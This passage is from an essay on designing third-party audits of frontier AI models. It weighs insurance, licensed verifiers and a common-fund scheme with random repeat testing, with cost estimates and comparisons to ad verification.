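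The main difficulty is that insurance policies have limits. In the earlier example, a $2 million audit cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million would save an expected $500,000, so it would not pay for the audit. It would break even at a limit of $2 billion.

Insurers also set prices from past claims, and they have few from catastrophic AI failures. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging such risks, and that independent audits would make an insurance market possible. If so, insurers can't be relied on to create the first audits, because they need the results before they will sell policies. Some insurers have begun excluding AI harms from coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday failures of AI products than for the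 deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

### How the designs handle advertising's problems

Advertisers still don't know how often DoubleVerify's labels are right, and AI audits could have the same gap. California's criteria cover a verifier's staff, methods and independence, so a verifier could meet them without showing how many dangerous models it would catch. Brundage and colleagues want public reports on whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but auditors who use the same faulty test will reach the same wrong conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding cases with known answers in evaluators' routine work, which comes closer to measuring accuracy. Good cases will be hard to build, because designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to is still notoriously difficult, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's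 *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

An insurer has a good reason to avoid false alarms, because it loses a premium each time it turns away a safe developer. A public tester has much less reason to avoid them, because voters would blame it for a disaster it missed, but few would notice a useful model that it delayed needlessly. A verifier that developers choose would probably be too lenient instead.

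**The incentive to be lenient** is the weakest point of the licensed market, because a developer can replace a strict verifier, just as it can replace an Illinois auditor. Public testers don't need the developer's money, but officials may go easy on a company if they want to work for it later or if their government sees it as a national asset.

**Data that the company controls.** Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a formal finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding records. Both rules work only when the auditor knows that something is missing. At the higher assurance levels, auditors would compare a company's computing power with the work its records account for, which might reveal an undisclosed training run.

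Customers may read accreditation too broadly. Assurance levels should reduce this risk, as should Kalkar and colleagues' rule that each finding applies only to a particular version and use. California's agency must also state on its website that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. But few customers will read that notice, and a developer could still advertise that a "state-approved verifier" had checked its model.

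### One audit under a common fund

A fifth design combines parts of the others. A public body assigns the auditor from an approved pool, developers pay into a common fund, and a second team repeats a random share of the tests. These repeat tests resemble the repeat readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar design, though they work for AI evaluation organisations that might gain from it.

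Suppose the body oversees five developers and has approved eight audit teams, each for particular kinds of work. One developer tells the body that it will soon release a new model. The body rules out any team with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, then picks one of the rest at random. The developer can object to the chosen team if it can document a conflict, but not because it expects a harsh report.

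Before testing begins, the team writes down which version of the model it will test, what would count as a failure and what access it needs. An independent arbitrator settles any dispute over access. The team then spends three weeks on the developer's premises and runs 400 tests on a saved copy of the model. Some tests use harmless questions from virologists and security researchers, so that the report covers needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.

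After the team submits its results, the public body picks 80 of the tests at random. A second team repeats them on the same copy without seeing the first team's results. If the first team had recorded 10 failures as passes, the 80 tests would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it had falsified only one result, the chance would be 20%. The body should therefore always include the few tests that matter most and choose the rest at random.

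The two teams may disagree even if both are careful. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in 10. If each team asks once, there is an 18% chance that only one of them gets the dangerous answer. Each team would have to ask many times and report a rate.

The developer and the public body receive the full report. The public gets a summary covering the version tested, the results, the gaps in access and how well the two teams agreed. The developer can correct factual errors and publish a reply, but it has no veto. If the model fails, a regulator decides whether to delay its release, and the developer pays for a retest after fixing the model. If the audit was poor, the team redoes the work at its own expense. The public body stops assigning work to teams that repeatedly make serious mistakes.

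The costs below use Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates for audits at levels 1 and 2. The other prices are assumptions. Leading developers each release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so five developers would need about 30 release checks a year.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of whole companies | 5 at $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
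| Checks of new models | 30 at $400,000 | $12 million |
| Repeat tests | 20% of the two items above | $3.9 million |
| Trials of the audit teams on models with planted flaws | 8 at $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| The public body's staff | 20 at $250,000 | $5 million |
| Total | | $30 million |

If the developers split this equally, each would pay $6 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 1.2%, close to the 1.4% of an ad budget that went to verification in the earlier example. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale, which would cost smaller developers less. Every developer would also have to commit staff time to the audits.

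The fund removes the developer's power to reward a lenient auditor, but it has several weak points:

- Repeat tests catch carelessness and fraud, but not a bad test, because both teams would get the same misleading result. The trials with planted flaws are there to catch this, though real flaws may be harder to find.
- The pool may be too small for random choice to mean much. If only two teams can test for biological weapons, each will know who is repeating its work and may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. A government laboratory could do the repeats instead.
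- Every team would depend on the public body for most of its income. A government that wanted to favour or punish a developer could put pressure on the auditors through the fund.
- Three weeks for each of six releases adds up to 18 weeks of testing a year. A developer could overlap some of this with its own preparations, but it would still have a reason to describe a major new model as a minor update.
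- Developers could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust whose money it cannot take back. Even so, Kalkar and colleagues note, the board relies on Meta to refill the trust. A law would have to make payment compulsory.

### Where advertising is a poor guide

Advertising has thousands of buyers and sellers, so outsiders may notice patterns in a verification firm's mistakes. If five AI developers each had one company audit a year, an overseer would have to wait 20 years to judge auditors on 100 audits.

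Changes made after a check also matter more in AI auditing than in ad verification. DoubleVerify labels each ad impression separately, so a change to a web page affects only later labels. Customers may rely on an AI audit for months while the developer connects the model to new tools or replaces it, so the audit needs an expiry date.

Some AI harms are too rare and severe to measure the way advertisers measure bot traffic. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, an auditor would need about three million independent trials without a failure. AI auditors therefore have to judge whether a developer's safeguards and reasoning are sound, which depends much more on expert opinion than counting ad impressions does.

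Secrecy is also more important in AI auditing than in ad verification. If a verification firm's methods leaked, some bots would get through until the firm changed its methods, but a developer cannot recall a stolen model. This favours a small number of very secure auditors, perhaps including public bodies that already handle classified information, even though a larger market would offer more competition and more second opinions.

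AI auditors have one advantage over ad verifiers. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, and a different team can test it months later, but nobody can rerun a finished ad auction with the same visitor and page.
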